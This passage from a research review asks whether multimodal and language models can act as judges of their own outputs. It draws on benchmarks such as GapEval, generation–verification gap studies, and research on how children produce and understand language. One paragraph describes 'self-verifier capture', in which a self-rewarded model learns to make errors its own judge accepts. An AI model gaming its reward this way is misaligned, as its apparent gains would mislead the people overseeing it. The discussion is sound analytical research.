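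The same study offers some support for self-judging. The probability Gemma gave a wrong answer while writing it did not predict whether it would later catch the error, but its stated confidence did. Checking therefore seems to use some information that writing does not. In the main experiment, Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy from 75.5% to about 82%.

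A developer who uses a model to filter its own output faces much the same problem whether the model accepts errors because it wrote them or because it finds them plausible. The model tends to generate what it finds plausible, so its errors are usually the ones it is most likely to accept as a judge. In either case, a low false-acceptance rate on errors from other sources does not guarantee a low rate on the model's own, so the developer has to test the judge on those.

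The two explanations suggest different repairs. If authorship were the cause, hiding the author or rewording the output should help. Jin and colleagues withheld the author's name and still found own-error dependence, though a judge might still recognise its own style. If plausibility is the cause, the judge needs evidence that makes the error look less plausible, such as the answer to a narrower question. An external judge would help only if it found different things plausible, which is far from certain for two models trained on similar data.

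### Where the three positions disagree

The positions disagree about whether a model is better at comprehension or generation, and about how much the answer matters. On the third view, even if a model were much better at comprehension, that would not show how many of its own errors it accepts when it acts as the judge.

West and colleagues' argument depends on people being better at understanding than at producing. If children sometimes say things correctly before they understand them, or adults miss many of their own slips of the tongue, then people share some of the models' failures.

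The positions also disagree on whether better questions help a model find its errors. If the understanding branch already has the knowledge to find a fault, as the first position holds, a well-chosen question should elicit that knowledge. "Wait" did this for planted errors, and MirageCheck did it for some natural ones. The third position predicts that even a careful series of questions will leave many errors in place where the model lacks the knowledge.

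The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model's own comprehension can be used to train its generation. If it can, self-reward and independently measured quality should rise together, as they did for X-Omni over 12,000 steps. But training may instead lead to self-verifier capture if the judge consistently accepts certain errors, because the model can then earn more reward by making those errors without improving in quality.

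## Which ability is ahead, and how the answer depends on measurement

Studies disagree about whether comprehension or generation is ahead partly because they score the two on different scales. If half of a set of pictures are right, random yes-or-no verdicts on them will be correct half the time, whereas a random string of image codes will almost never produce a red cake and a purple chair. The usual correction subtracts the score from guessing and rescales what is left:

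corrected accuracy = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)

Suppose a model draws 60% of prompts correctly and judges 75% of pictures correctly. Its comprehension looks 15 points ahead of its generation, but correcting for guessing lowers the judging score to 50%, which puts comprehension 10 points behind.

GPT-5.4's results on basketball scores show how large the effect is in a real model. It produced the right score half the time, and it judged 84% of an even mix of right and wrong scores correctly. Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is 50% here. That leaves 34 points for judging, compared with 50 for generation, but a perfect judge would get only 50 on this scale. With the rescaling above, judging gets 68%, and its lead over generation shrinks from the uncorrected 34 points to 18. The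 accuracy of guessing also depends on the mix of answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time.

Correcting for guessing doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Davidson and colleagues point out that rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London", so the judge's score depends partly on which wrong answers it is shown. Pictures are also harder to score than one-word answers, which a program can compare with a key. A person, an object detector or another model has to interpret each picture, and every misreading changes the generator's score.

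### One question, two forms of answer

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called GapEval, released in February 2026, to make the comparison fairer. A model can answer each of its 646 questions in text or with an image. For example, one version asks "Who is he?" and the other asks for a picture of him. There are four tasks:

- World knowledge covers people, animals, plants, landmarks and works of culture. One prompt asks for a photo of the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* without naming him.
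- Instruction following gives the model a picture and an edit to make. It either describes the edited picture or produces it.
- Numerical perception shows two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, and asks the model to swap the numbers.
- Reasoning includes physics, logic, algorithm diagrams and exam questions.

Every model answered each question ten times in each form, and GPT-5-mini marked the answers right or wrong against a reference. It agreed with human markers on 92% of 200 samples.

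The table gives BAGEL's results as percentages of questions. The last three columns follow from the share that it got right in both forms.

| Task | Right in text | Right in image | Right in text only | Right in image only | Share of wrong images with a right text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.17 | 58.50 | 35.9 | 6.3 | 87% |
| Instruction following | 59.15 | 75.74 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 53% |
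| Numerical perception | 17.00 | 8.40 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 16% |
| Reasoning | 35.67 | 5.38 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 35% |

BAGEL's comprehension is 30 points ahead of its generation on world knowledge and 17 points behind on instruction following, so which ability looks stronger depends on the task. Across eleven unified models, text answers did better in 40 of the 44 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions are on instruction following (BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). The fourth is OneCAT on numerical perception, where the gap is less than a point.

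The form of the question may partly explain those exceptions. OmniGen2 made 56% of the edits correctly but described only 10% of them correctly. In the text version, a model has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet, which is an unusual thing to write, while in the image version it can keep most of the original picture. Neither version has the model inspect a finished edit, which is what a self-judge does.

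The marking is also less certain for some tasks than for others. GPT-5-mini took the text half of the test and got 30% of the numerical questions right, the highest score of any model. When it marks a picture, the reference gives the correct number of ducks, but the model still has to count the ones in the picture. Its agreement with people could therefore be well below 92% on this task. Wang and colleagues repeated the marking with Gemini 3 Flash and got a similar ranking of models, though the two markers could both have miscounted.

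### What the gap score measures

GapEval also gives each model a gap score from 0 to 100. The score comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. The chance of a right answer in text depends on the model's ability θ and the difficulty β:

P(right in text) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_text − β_text))

The same formula applies to images. The score then combines the difference in ability with two other quantities, F, the share of questions the model gets wrong in both forms, and S, the share it gets right in both:

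d = |θ_text − θ_image| × e^(2(F − S))

gap score = 100 × d ÷ (1 + d)

Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a high score doesn't show which ability is ahead. The second factor also raises the score of a model that does badly in both forms. If the two abilities differ by 1 point, the score approaches 88 for a model that is nearly always wrong and 12 for one that is nearly always right. On numerical perception, EMU3.5 got 3% right in text and none in images, and its gap score was 93. BAGEL had a 17-point difference on instruction following but scored only 57.

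Item response theory doesn't solve the problem of unequal difficulty either. In it, a model's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty. Raising every model's text ability, the assumed average text ability and the text difficulty by the same amount would fit the results equally well but change every gap. We therefore can't tell from the results alone whether text scores are high because the models are good at answering in text or because the text questions are easier. The raw percentages are more useful for judging whether a model could supervise itself.

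### Ahead, but too weak to count

On numerical perception, BAGEL was right twice as often in text as in images, so its comprehension was ahead of its generation, but its text answers were still wrong 83% of the time. Of the numerical questions it drew wrongly, it answered only 16% correctly in text, compared with 87% for world knowledge. A reward based on BAGEL's own comprehension could plausibly correct many of its pictures of landmarks, but few of its pictures of three birds and two ducks. The reward might correct more than 16% of the numerical errors, because checking a finished picture may be easier than counting two kinds of object and swapping the numbers. But Janus-Pro, which only had to check its images, still accepted at least 94% of the wrong ones on GenEval's counting prompts.

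*ABACUS* (2026) describes how a unified model may correctly count four apples in a photograph but be unable to draw exactly four. Even with this lead over the generator, the understanding branch can't reliably supervise counting. The paper proposes first training the understanding branch to count, then freezing it and using it to improve the generator.

### Teaching a fact to one side

If both branches drew on the same knowledge, anything the judge learned would reach the generator too. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL on new and altered facts. For altered facts, they swapped the names within about 50 pairs of common objects, so that a model had to call a picture of a camera a microwave, or draw a microwave when asked for a camera. For new facts, they started with about 2,000 obscure landmarks, celebrities and organisms and kept about 100 that none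 of the models could recognise or draw.

Training either understanding or generation had little effect on the other. BAGEL and OmniGen2 barely changed their drawings after learning the swapped names through understanding. Show-o's answers about pictures likewise barely changed after it learned the names through drawing, even though its two branches share a transformer. New facts transferred between the two abilities slightly more than swapped names did. Show-o's understanding accuracy reached about 0.8 within a few thousand training steps, while its generation took much longer to approach that level.

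BAGEL's result is weaker evidence than the other two. Fine-tuning it on only one task destroyed its ability on the other, so Wang and colleagues mixed the altered facts with BAGEL's standard training data for both tasks. Swapping the names of familiar objects is also a harsh test, since the model has to overwrite names it was trained on thousands of times.

The judge will reject correct new pictures if only the generator has learned a change. If only the judge has learned it, the judge will reject outdated pictures, and those rejections could then be used to train the generator. The first position depends on the second case, which the speed of learning in Show-o makes more likely.

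The experiments seem to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that retraining Janus-Pro to draw also improved its judgement, but their win rate counts only verdicts that changed, so a small amount of transfer would fit both results. Other studies have found more transfer. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (the controlled study from 2025) removed mentions of weather from the training captions and nearly all of them from the practice questions, but left them in the drawing data. Models trained on both understanding and drawing still learned to identify the weather much better than models trained only on understanding. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025), by contrast, researchers taught the understanding side facts about invented characters and found a gap between understanding and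 generation when they asked for images based on those facts.

*Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A model was taught a made-up word for a particular 3D object. When trained only to caption the object, it could also draw it. When trained only to draw the object, it could pick the word from a list but not produce it. A multiple-choice test would therefore have shown transfer in both directions, while an open question would have shown it only from captioning to drawing. Both tasks could use the new link between word and object if it entered early enough in the computation they share.

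### Why knowledge fails to reach the picture

To find where knowledge gets lost, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GIR-Bench*, chose 300 animals, plants and places and wrote a description that implied each one without naming it. Unified models answered questions about photographs of these subjects with 0.87 to 0.97 accuracy. The images they generated from the descriptions scored between 0.20 and 0.69, with the open models in the lower part of the range.

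The two sets of scores are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The drawing score is the average similarity between the generated image and a set of reference photographs, as measured by a separate vision model, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of the drawings are right. A fairer comparison keeps the measure fixed and changes the prompt. When Li and colleagues named the subject instead of describing it, every model's drawings improved, often by a lot, which shows that the models could draw more than they managed to draw from a description.

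In one example, BAGEL failed to carry its reasoning into the picture. The prompt implied the words "I Have a Dream", and BAGEL worked them out in its written reasoning before drawing, but the words did not appear in the picture. When the researchers gave BAGEL the expanded prompt from that reasoning as a new request, it drew the words correctly.

Li and colleagues propose three causes. First, the reasoning happens in the language part of the model, and the image generator, trained mainly for visual quality, doesn't follow it. Second, many models pass information to the generator through a narrow connection that drops detail. Third, training data pair a finished caption with a finished picture and rarely show the steps between them. The narrow connection can't be the whole explanation, because BAGEL failed even though its experts exchange information in every layer. The first cause fits the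 example best, and it is encouraging for self-supervision because a judge that has worked out the answer could detect that the picture lacks it.

*GIR-Bench* uses task-specific checks where it can, because a general multimodal judge sometimes accepted images that only resembled the target, such as a Lotus Temple with the wrong structure. For a prompt asking for ducks and dogs with four animals and ten legs in total, the image passes only if a detector finds three ducks and one dog. The detector is also a multimodal model, InternVL3.5-38B, so the check still depends on a model's visual perception, though less than a general judge does.

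The form of the answer can also affect scores more than the ability a test is meant to measure. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models answer 2,164 questions in text and then as white words on a black image. BAGEL's correctness score was 77 in text and 0.17 in images. It scored only 11 when it was given the right answer to copy into an image, so most of the drop would have happened even if it had known every answer. Jiang and colleagues argue that poor lettering is not the cause, because scores for copying and answering hardly correlate within most models. But both scores were so close to zero that there was little variation to correlate.

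A model may also hold information that neither its answers nor its drawings reveal. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, gave six unified models 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one object, attribute, number or spatial relation. They compared how much each change altered the model's internal representations on the generation and understanding sides, after adjusting for the change in raw pixels. The generation side was more sensitive for every model and every kind of change, with the smallest advantage for number.

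A representation can register a change that the model can't put into words, so sensitivity alone doesn't show comprehension. But when Ru and colleagues trained the understanding branch to read the generation-side representation, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in all 15 combinations of model and test, with average gains of about 4 to 6 points. A model acting as a judge may therefore miss a fault that is represented elsewhere in the same model.

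### Measuring a judge by what it selects

Accuracy can make a useless judge look far ahead of its generator. BAGEL drew 8.4% of the numerical questions correctly, so a judge that rejected every picture would be right 91.6% of the time, 83 points ahead, but would select nothing. A judge can also be useful while behind its generator. Suppose a model draws 90% of prompts correctly, and its judge accepts 85% of the right pictures and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is right only 82.5% of the time, but 95% of the pictures it accepts are right, compared with 90% of all the pictures drawn.

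Researchers at OpenAI avoided this problem early on by scoring every ability in terms of the output it produces. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned language models to summarise passages, detect flawed summaries and write critiques. They compared three figures:

- generator: the average quality of one summary
- discriminator: the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by the model's own flaw detector
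- critique: the quality of the better of two summaries, as chosen by how serious a flaw the model could describe and a person could confirm

This is best-of-N selection with N = 2. It needs no passing score, and it compares answers to the same question, so recognizing that one question is harder than another doesn't raise the judge's score. The discriminator and the critiques usually improved on the generator, except where the models couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, the discriminator did better than the critiques, which suggests that the models could detect flaws they could not describe. For six-digit addition, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and warned that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. The models are more than four years old, so the method matters more now than the scores. The distinction between detecting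 and describing a fault still applies when a unified model has to revise a picture.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the same idea into a general definition. The generation–verification gap is the average quality of a model's outputs after its judge has selected or reweighted them, minus the average quality before:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

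Here f is the generator and g is the judge. The judge gives each output a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, which is 1 or 0 if the judge only keeps or discards outputs. The expression f[w(û_g)] denotes the weighted outputs, and J is their average true quality. For a self-judge, f and g are the same model.

With a yes-or-no filter on one prompt, the definition reduces to a simple formula. If a is the share of outputs that are right, p the share of right outputs accepted and q the share of wrong outputs accepted, then

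gap = a(1 − a)(p − q) ÷ (ap + (1 − a)q)

The gap shrinks to zero as a approaches 1, because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. They say the gap also shrinks because the few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The table shows both effects.

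| Outputs right before filtering | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 15.0 points | 17% |
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 21.8 points | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 30% | 0.7 points | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 80% | 0.1 points | 11% |

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from several families of language models. On mathematics problems, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or got worse. With some ways of asking for a verdict, the relative gap rose steadily with the compute used to train the model. Some medium-sized models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring, but not when the score was the probability of the word "Correct".

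The advantage of checking also depended on the task. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, only the largest models improved. Self-selection raised Qwen-2 72B from 9% to 26% but didn't improve the 7B version. A check that is easy in principle doesn't help if the model can't carry it out, which is probably also the problem with counting objects in a picture.

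When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it. This fits OpenAI's safety tests, where the safety model missed a larger share of the violating images from the mode that produced fewer of them.

### Newer evidence on facts and reasoning

Davidson and colleagues (May 2026) found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, which seems to contradict the near-zero gap on trivia. But *Mind the Gap* had models select among their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong ones. The gap also depends on how well the training data covers a fact. In GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither ability worked for facts with very little coverage. As coverage increased, verification worked first, and generation then caught up. The gap is a stage in learning a fact, so a test made up mostly of facts that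 a model knows well or not at all will show little of it.

More reasoning didn't close the gap in these newer models. It left overall accuracy about the same, but made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The models were also worse at rejecting wrong answers that would have been right at another time. When the question was which song held a given Billboard chart position in a given week, they accepted the song from a week earlier or later more often than a random top-ten song.

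Davidson and colleagues separate gaps in factual knowledge from computational gaps, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, and aesthetic gaps, where a model can recognise quality that it can't produce. Their results cover only gaps in factual knowledge. A single picture can involve all three, so a model might be able to judge the composition but not whether the plants are drawn accurately.

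*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) compared self-judgement with perfect judgement on puzzles in which each person always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who is who. Google's Gemma 3 models trained on preference pairs they had labelled themselves, either by giving repeated verdicts or by revising an answer until they accepted it. An "oracle" version used the known solutions to label the pairs. The table gives accuracy after one round of training, with the best setting for the verdicts.

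| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own feedback and revision | Known solutions | Best self-judged gain as a share of the oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Qi and colleagues infer that a model must already solve about 30% of the puzzles before its verdicts contain more signal than noise. The evidence for such a capability threshold is good, but its position is uncertain because none of the Gemma models started between 8% and 31%. A Qwen model that started at 18% didn't improve on the puzzles, but it had trained on other reasoning problems. The headline shortfall of 8 to 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model is also somewhat too large for the simpler methods, because it compares all the methods with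 an oracle that had two stages of training. Against an oracle with one stage, the methods in the table fall short by 4 to 6 points.

Self-training raised the chance that a single attempt was right, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was. It therefore made models more likely to choose solutions they could already find, but did not teach them to find new ones. The gains were much smaller on general mathematics problems, where a flawed solution can look convincing. On one standard test, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%.

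### Which claims survive

The first position is right that comprehension is usually ahead in unified models, at least when measured by correct answers to matched questions. But whether comprehension can supervise generation depends on whether using the model's judgments to select among its outputs improves the results, which GapEval doesn't measure. In language models, selection helps when the model is already fairly capable and can check the task. BAGEL's text scores suggest that world knowledge may meet those conditions and that counting does not.

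The second position is right that generation can lead on particular tasks, as it did for BAGEL on instruction following. The broader explanation, that generative training builds the ability to produce before the ability to recognise, did poorly in the tests by Davidson and colleagues. It does poorly here too, because Show-o learned swapped names faster through understanding. None of these measures includes people, so they don't test West and colleagues' main claim, which compares models with people.

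The evidence does support a weaker form of the second position, that a judge becomes less useful as its generator improves. Retraining doesn't necessarily restore the judge's advantage. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had selected, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the models produced a narrower range of answers.

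## Production and comprehension in children

West and colleagues' comparison of models with people assumes that people understand at least as well as they produce. Young children are a good test of that assumption, because the gap between what they can say correctly and what they can understand correctly is still large enough to measure. Linguists call this gap a production–comprehension asymmetry. Comprehension is usually ahead, but children use some constructions correctly years before they can reliably interpret them in other people's speech.

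### Understanding usually comes first

Babies say their first words at around twelve months and seem to understand some words a few months earlier. In *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* (2025), parents of twelve infants aged 13 to 16 months reported that their children understood 42 words on average and said 9. The pattern appears in other languages too. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study by Bornstein and Hendricks (2012) of more than 100,000 young children in sixteen developing countries, which found that comprehension typically comes before production and exceeds it.

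*Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016) sets out an argument that comprehension has to come before production, then describes exceptions to it. The argument is that a child must already know what a word means to use it to convey that meaning. The exceptions depend on the difference between knowing when to use a form and being able to work out what someone else meant by it.

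Vocabulary counts may also make the pattern look more universal than it is. The counts usually come from questionnaires in which parents mark the words their child knows. *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross-Syndrome Evidence* (D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) used a 418-word British questionnaire that counts a word as produced only if the child also understands it, so a child's production score can't exceed the comprehension score. Some parents of children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that weakens visual and spatial abilities, have said that their children use many words without understanding them. This questionnaire wouldn't count those words.

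The gap between how many words children understand and how many they say varies. D'Souza and colleagues used data from 1,210 typically developing children to predict how many words a child says from how many the child understands. Of 67 children with Williams syndrome, 47 said more words than predicted. Only 9 of 27 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 15 with fragile X syndrome did, so slow language development alone doesn't explain the smaller gap in Williams syndrome.

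Limited control of the mouth and tongue partly explains why children usually understand more words than they say, but adults also understand more words than they use. D'Souza and colleagues point to a difference between the tasks. A child who hears "dog" has to link one word to many different-looking animals, while a child naming a golden retriever has to choose "dog" over "animal", "puppy", "pet" and other candidates. Tests often widen this difference because children pick from a few pictures in comprehension but from their whole vocabulary in production.

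The researchers also built a small neural network with one map for sounds and another for sights, and strengthened the links between units that were active together. When they impaired its visual side, the network stored individual examples instead of general categories, and the gap between its comprehension and production shrank, as in Williams syndrome. This is a plausible mechanism for the smaller gap, but it is weaker evidence about the usual gap, because the researchers chose the standard network's settings so that comprehension would be ahead.

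### Where children speak better than they understand

Word order is the best-studied exception. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers (2005), in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, discuss an experiment that Chapman and Miller published in 1975, with 15 English-speaking children aged 20 to 32 months. When the children described one doll hitting another, they put the subject before the object 83.7% of the time. They then heard sentences and acted them out with toys:

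| Sentence type | Acted out correctly |
|---|---|
| The girl is hitting the car | 93.8% |
| The boy is hitting the girl | 66.5% |
| The car is hitting the boat | 65.2% |
| The car is hitting the boy | 50.1% |

Children can score well on comprehension by guessing what is likely to happen. Performance in the first row is excellent, but a child who ignored word order and always made the living thing the actor would also get those sentences right. Only the last row, where that guess conflicts with the word order, shows how much the children relied on the order.

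Toddlers find it hard to act out sentences, so *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* (Cannizzaro and Hendriks, 2020) used an easier comprehension test with Dutch children. A child heard a sentence such as "The car is pushing the cow" and pointed to one of two moving pictures, which differed only in who was pushing whom. In the production task, the child saw one picture and described it to a puppet whose eyes were closed. The 16 sentences combined animals and vehicles in every role.

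| Group | Chose the right picture | Used the right word order |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year-olds | 54% | 81% |
| Three-year-olds | 70% | 92% |
| Adults | 97% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% in the picture task, so the two-year-olds were barely above chance. Random word order would also give about 50% in the speaking task, because the scoring considered only whether the subject or the object came first. The two columns are therefore easier to compare than a model's drawing and judging scores, where guessing raises only the judging score.

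The figure for two-year-olds' speech is unreliable because only five of the fifteen children produced enough usable sentences to be included. Most of the other ten may have been worse at speaking than the table suggests. The result for three-year-olds is more reliable. Their production score would still be about 78% if every unusable utterance counted as wrong, including all those from the one child left out of the analysis.

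Children learning Turkish show a larger gap between production and comprehension. Turkish past-tense sentences carry the ending -dı if the speaker experienced the event directly, and -mış if the speaker inferred it or heard about it from someone else. Ünal and Papafragou had a puppet perform actions in a toy theatre. Sometimes the curtain stayed open, and sometimes it closed during the action, so that children saw only, for example, a flat balloon and then an inflated one. Three-year-olds used -dı for 91% of the events they had seen and 7% of those they had inferred. Adults used it for 100% and 11%.

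Other children of the same ages then watched two versions of an event, one with the curtain open throughout and one with it closed for the action. They heard a sentence and had to pick the version it described. Three-year-olds chose the open-curtain version 57% of the time whichever ending they heard. Adults chose it 96% of the time after -dı and 15% after -mış. The five- and six-year-olds chose it 67% of the time after -dı and 46% after -mış. This hints at some understanding, but with only ten children the difference was not statistically significant.

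Pronouns are a third case. When children under six hear "Ernie washed him" and Bert is also present, they often take it to mean that Ernie washed himself. They understand "Ernie washed himself" correctly, and they don't confuse "him" and "himself" when they speak.

### How much the tests explain

A child in a comprehension experiment may have to remember a sentence, compare two scenes and work out what the adult wants, so a wrong answer need not mean that the child doesn't know the construction. Production tests can overestimate what children know if they repeat phrases they have memorised. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) raises the same concern about task demands in tests of models.

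Easier tests have narrowed some gaps between production and comprehension. English-speaking children add the -s in "she runs" by age two or three, but they don't reliably use it to tell one actor from several until after five. Yet 19-month-olds were already sensitive to it in an experiment that measured only how long they turned their heads towards a sound.

The word-order gap is harder to explain this way. Cannizzaro and Hendriks also recorded where children looked when they didn't have to respond. Their share of looks at the right picture never rose above 60%, while adults reached almost 80%. The comparison is imperfect, because the adults were choosing a picture and the three-year-olds may have been bored. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because children did better when the subject was an animal and when the object was a vehicle, which a general difficulty with pointing at pictures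 wouldn't explain. The children's good production scores are also unlikely to come from memorised phrases, because they had to describe new scenes.

Ünal and Papafragou tried two simpler tests of the Turkish endings. In one, two puppets described the same event with different endings, and the child said which puppet "said it better". Three-year-olds preferred -dı for 56% of seen events and 41% of inferred ones, and neither figure differed reliably from chance. The same children got 87% of the control questions about object names right, so they understood the task.

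The other test, for four- to six-year-olds, required only one comparison. The child and one puppet watched an event while a second puppet peeked at something behind a closed curtain. The child then heard a description of the visible event and decided which puppet had said it. If the ending didn't fit how the first puppet had learned about the event, the child should have chosen the second. Children chose the first puppet about equally often whether or not the ending fitted.

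These groups had only 9 to 13 children each, so the tests could have missed partial understanding. *Children’s understanding of source reliability and knowledge generalizability from grammatical cues* cites research in which children trusted information from direct experience more than hearsay. Children may learn something useful from grammatical cues before they can match an ending to an event.

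### One grammar with different results for speaker and listener

Hendriks and her co-authors explain the word-order errors with Optimality Theory, which treats a grammar as a ranked list of constraints that can conflict. A speaker chooses the best form for a given meaning, and a listener chooses the best meaning for a given form. In both cases, one option beats another if it does better on the highest-ranked constraint on which they differ.

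Two constraints matter here:

- Precedence: the subject comes before the object.
- Prominence: the subject is more animate than the object. Two animate or two inanimate nouns violate this once, and an inanimate subject with an animate object violates it twice.

English-speaking adults rank Precedence above Prominence. Suppose a young child has the same constraints but ranks Prominence above Precedence, and consider a car hitting a boy.

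| Task | Option | Violations of Prominence | Violations of Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand "The car is hitting the boy" | The car hits the boy | 2 | 0 |
| Understand "The car is hitting the boy" | The boy hits the car | 0 | 1 |
| Describe a car hitting a boy | "The car is hitting the boy" | 2 | 0 |
| Describe a car hitting a boy | "The boy is hitting the car" | 2 | 1 |

When listening, the child considers Prominence first. The correct meaning violates it twice and the reversed meaning doesn't violate it, so the child concludes that the boy hit the car. An adult considers Precedence first and reaches the correct meaning.

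When speaking, the child already knows that the car did the hitting. Both word orders describe that event, so both violate Prominence twice, and the choice between them depends on Precedence. The child therefore says "The car is hitting the boy", as an adult would. The child's ranking is wrong in both tasks but causes an error only in listening.

The account correctly predicts which sentences children find easiest and hardest, but it is less accurate about how often they understand them. A fixed ranking implies that children should always misread "The car is hitting the boy" and always understand sentences with two animate or two inanimate nouns. In fact, they got sentences of the first kind right half the time and the others only about two-thirds of the time. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that visual cues and world knowledge also affect which noun seems more prominent.

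Animacy also affected production in the Dutch study, which the theory doesn't predict. Children used the right word order more often when the subject was an animal. Cannizzaro and Hendriks suggest that words for living things may be easier to retrieve from memory. However, adults were slower and slightly less accurate at choosing the right picture when the subject was a vehicle, as expected if Prominence is still active in their grammar but ranked lower. A rule of thumb that living things do the pushing would explain much of this evidence without making animacy part of the grammar.

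If the account is right, a speaker and a listener can disagree despite having the same knowledge, even when they are the same person. The two branches of a unified model could also disagree despite sharing weights.

### Taking the speaker's perspective

Ünal and Papafragou explain the Turkish result differently. Speakers need to know only how they themselves learned about an event to choose an ending, but listeners have to work out how someone else learned about it, which young children find hard. Their last experiment supports this explanation because children had difficulty reasoning about another person's evidence, but not their own, even when there were no endings to interpret.

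Hendriks and Spenader (2006) give a related explanation for pronouns. They argue that a listener who hears "Ernie washed him" has to consider what else the speaker could have said. If the speaker had meant Ernie, "himself" would have been the better choice, so "him" must refer to someone else. Children can choose the right pronoun when speaking without that reasoning.

Perspective-taking doesn't explain the word-order errors nearly as well, since "The car is pushing the cow" means the same thing whatever the speaker knows. So the reverse gaps probably have more than one cause.

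### What language models add

Children's comprehension usually develops ahead of their production, and explanations often cite the physical difficulty of speech or the child's wish to communicate. Neither applies to language models, so *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models show the same gap. Production was harder for both text-only and vision–language models. The gap was smaller in models with more training and larger for predicates, such as verbs, than for nouns, and children show both patterns.

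Other research on infants is consistent with the difference between predicates and nouns. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed parents of 208 infants aged 8 to 20 months who heard one of two East African languages. Verbs made up less than 10% of the first words the infants said but 15% of the first words they understood.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the structure of the two tasks. A speaker has to select one particular word, while a listener usually only needs to pick the right response from a few that make sense in context. The results show that a gap can arise without speech muscles or a wish to communicate, though both may still widen it in children.

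Drawing a picture and judging one differ in the same way, so a unified model's lead in comprehension may be weak evidence that the judge has information the generator lacks.

Task structure may also help explain when production comes before comprehension, reversing the usual order. In all three reversed cases, the speaker has a narrow choice: two word orders, two endings, or "him" and "himself". The listener also has about two meanings to choose from. Production therefore loses its usual disadvantage, and any extra difficulty in listening can make comprehension lag. This is a conjecture, since Hu and colleagues didn't test these constructions. For a self-judge, it would mean that comprehension has the least advantage when a right and a wrong picture differ in a single detail. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell sharply on such pairs.

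A different kind of human asymmetry was much less apparent in models. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "John infuriated Bill" and "John praised Bill". People asked to continue the story tend to mention John next after the first sentence and Bill after the second. If the continuation already begins with "He", they become more likely to take "He" to mean John after either sentence. The preference for the subject rises by 16.8 percentage points for verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 for verbs like "praise".

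Lam and colleagues tested four models with four kinds of prompt, and only six of the sixteen combinations showed a shift in the human direction. Llama-70B came closest to the human results, with shifts of 20.8 and 31 points, when asked a yes-or-no question about whether the subject would come next. Even then, the choice of verb affected its answers less than half as much as it affected people's. Asking models to continue the story, which is what the people had done, gave some of the least human-like results. Either continuation is acceptable, so the study compares preferences and can't show whether production or comprehension is stronger.

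West and colleagues need a stronger claim about people than the evidence from children supports. Comprehension usually develops before production, but on some constructions it lags for years. A model that uses a form correctly and then misreads it is therefore doing what human learners also do. Adults did well at both production and comprehension in the Dutch and Turkish studies, so the children's lag in comprehension doesn't show that adults have one. These experiments also tested how well children understood other people's sentences, whereas a model judging itself has to find errors in its own output.

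## How adults detect errors in their own speech

Adults understand their own language well, yet they leave many of their slips uncorrected. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed recordings of 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could redraw them. The speakers used a wrong colour name 472 times and corrected 218 of these errors (46%).

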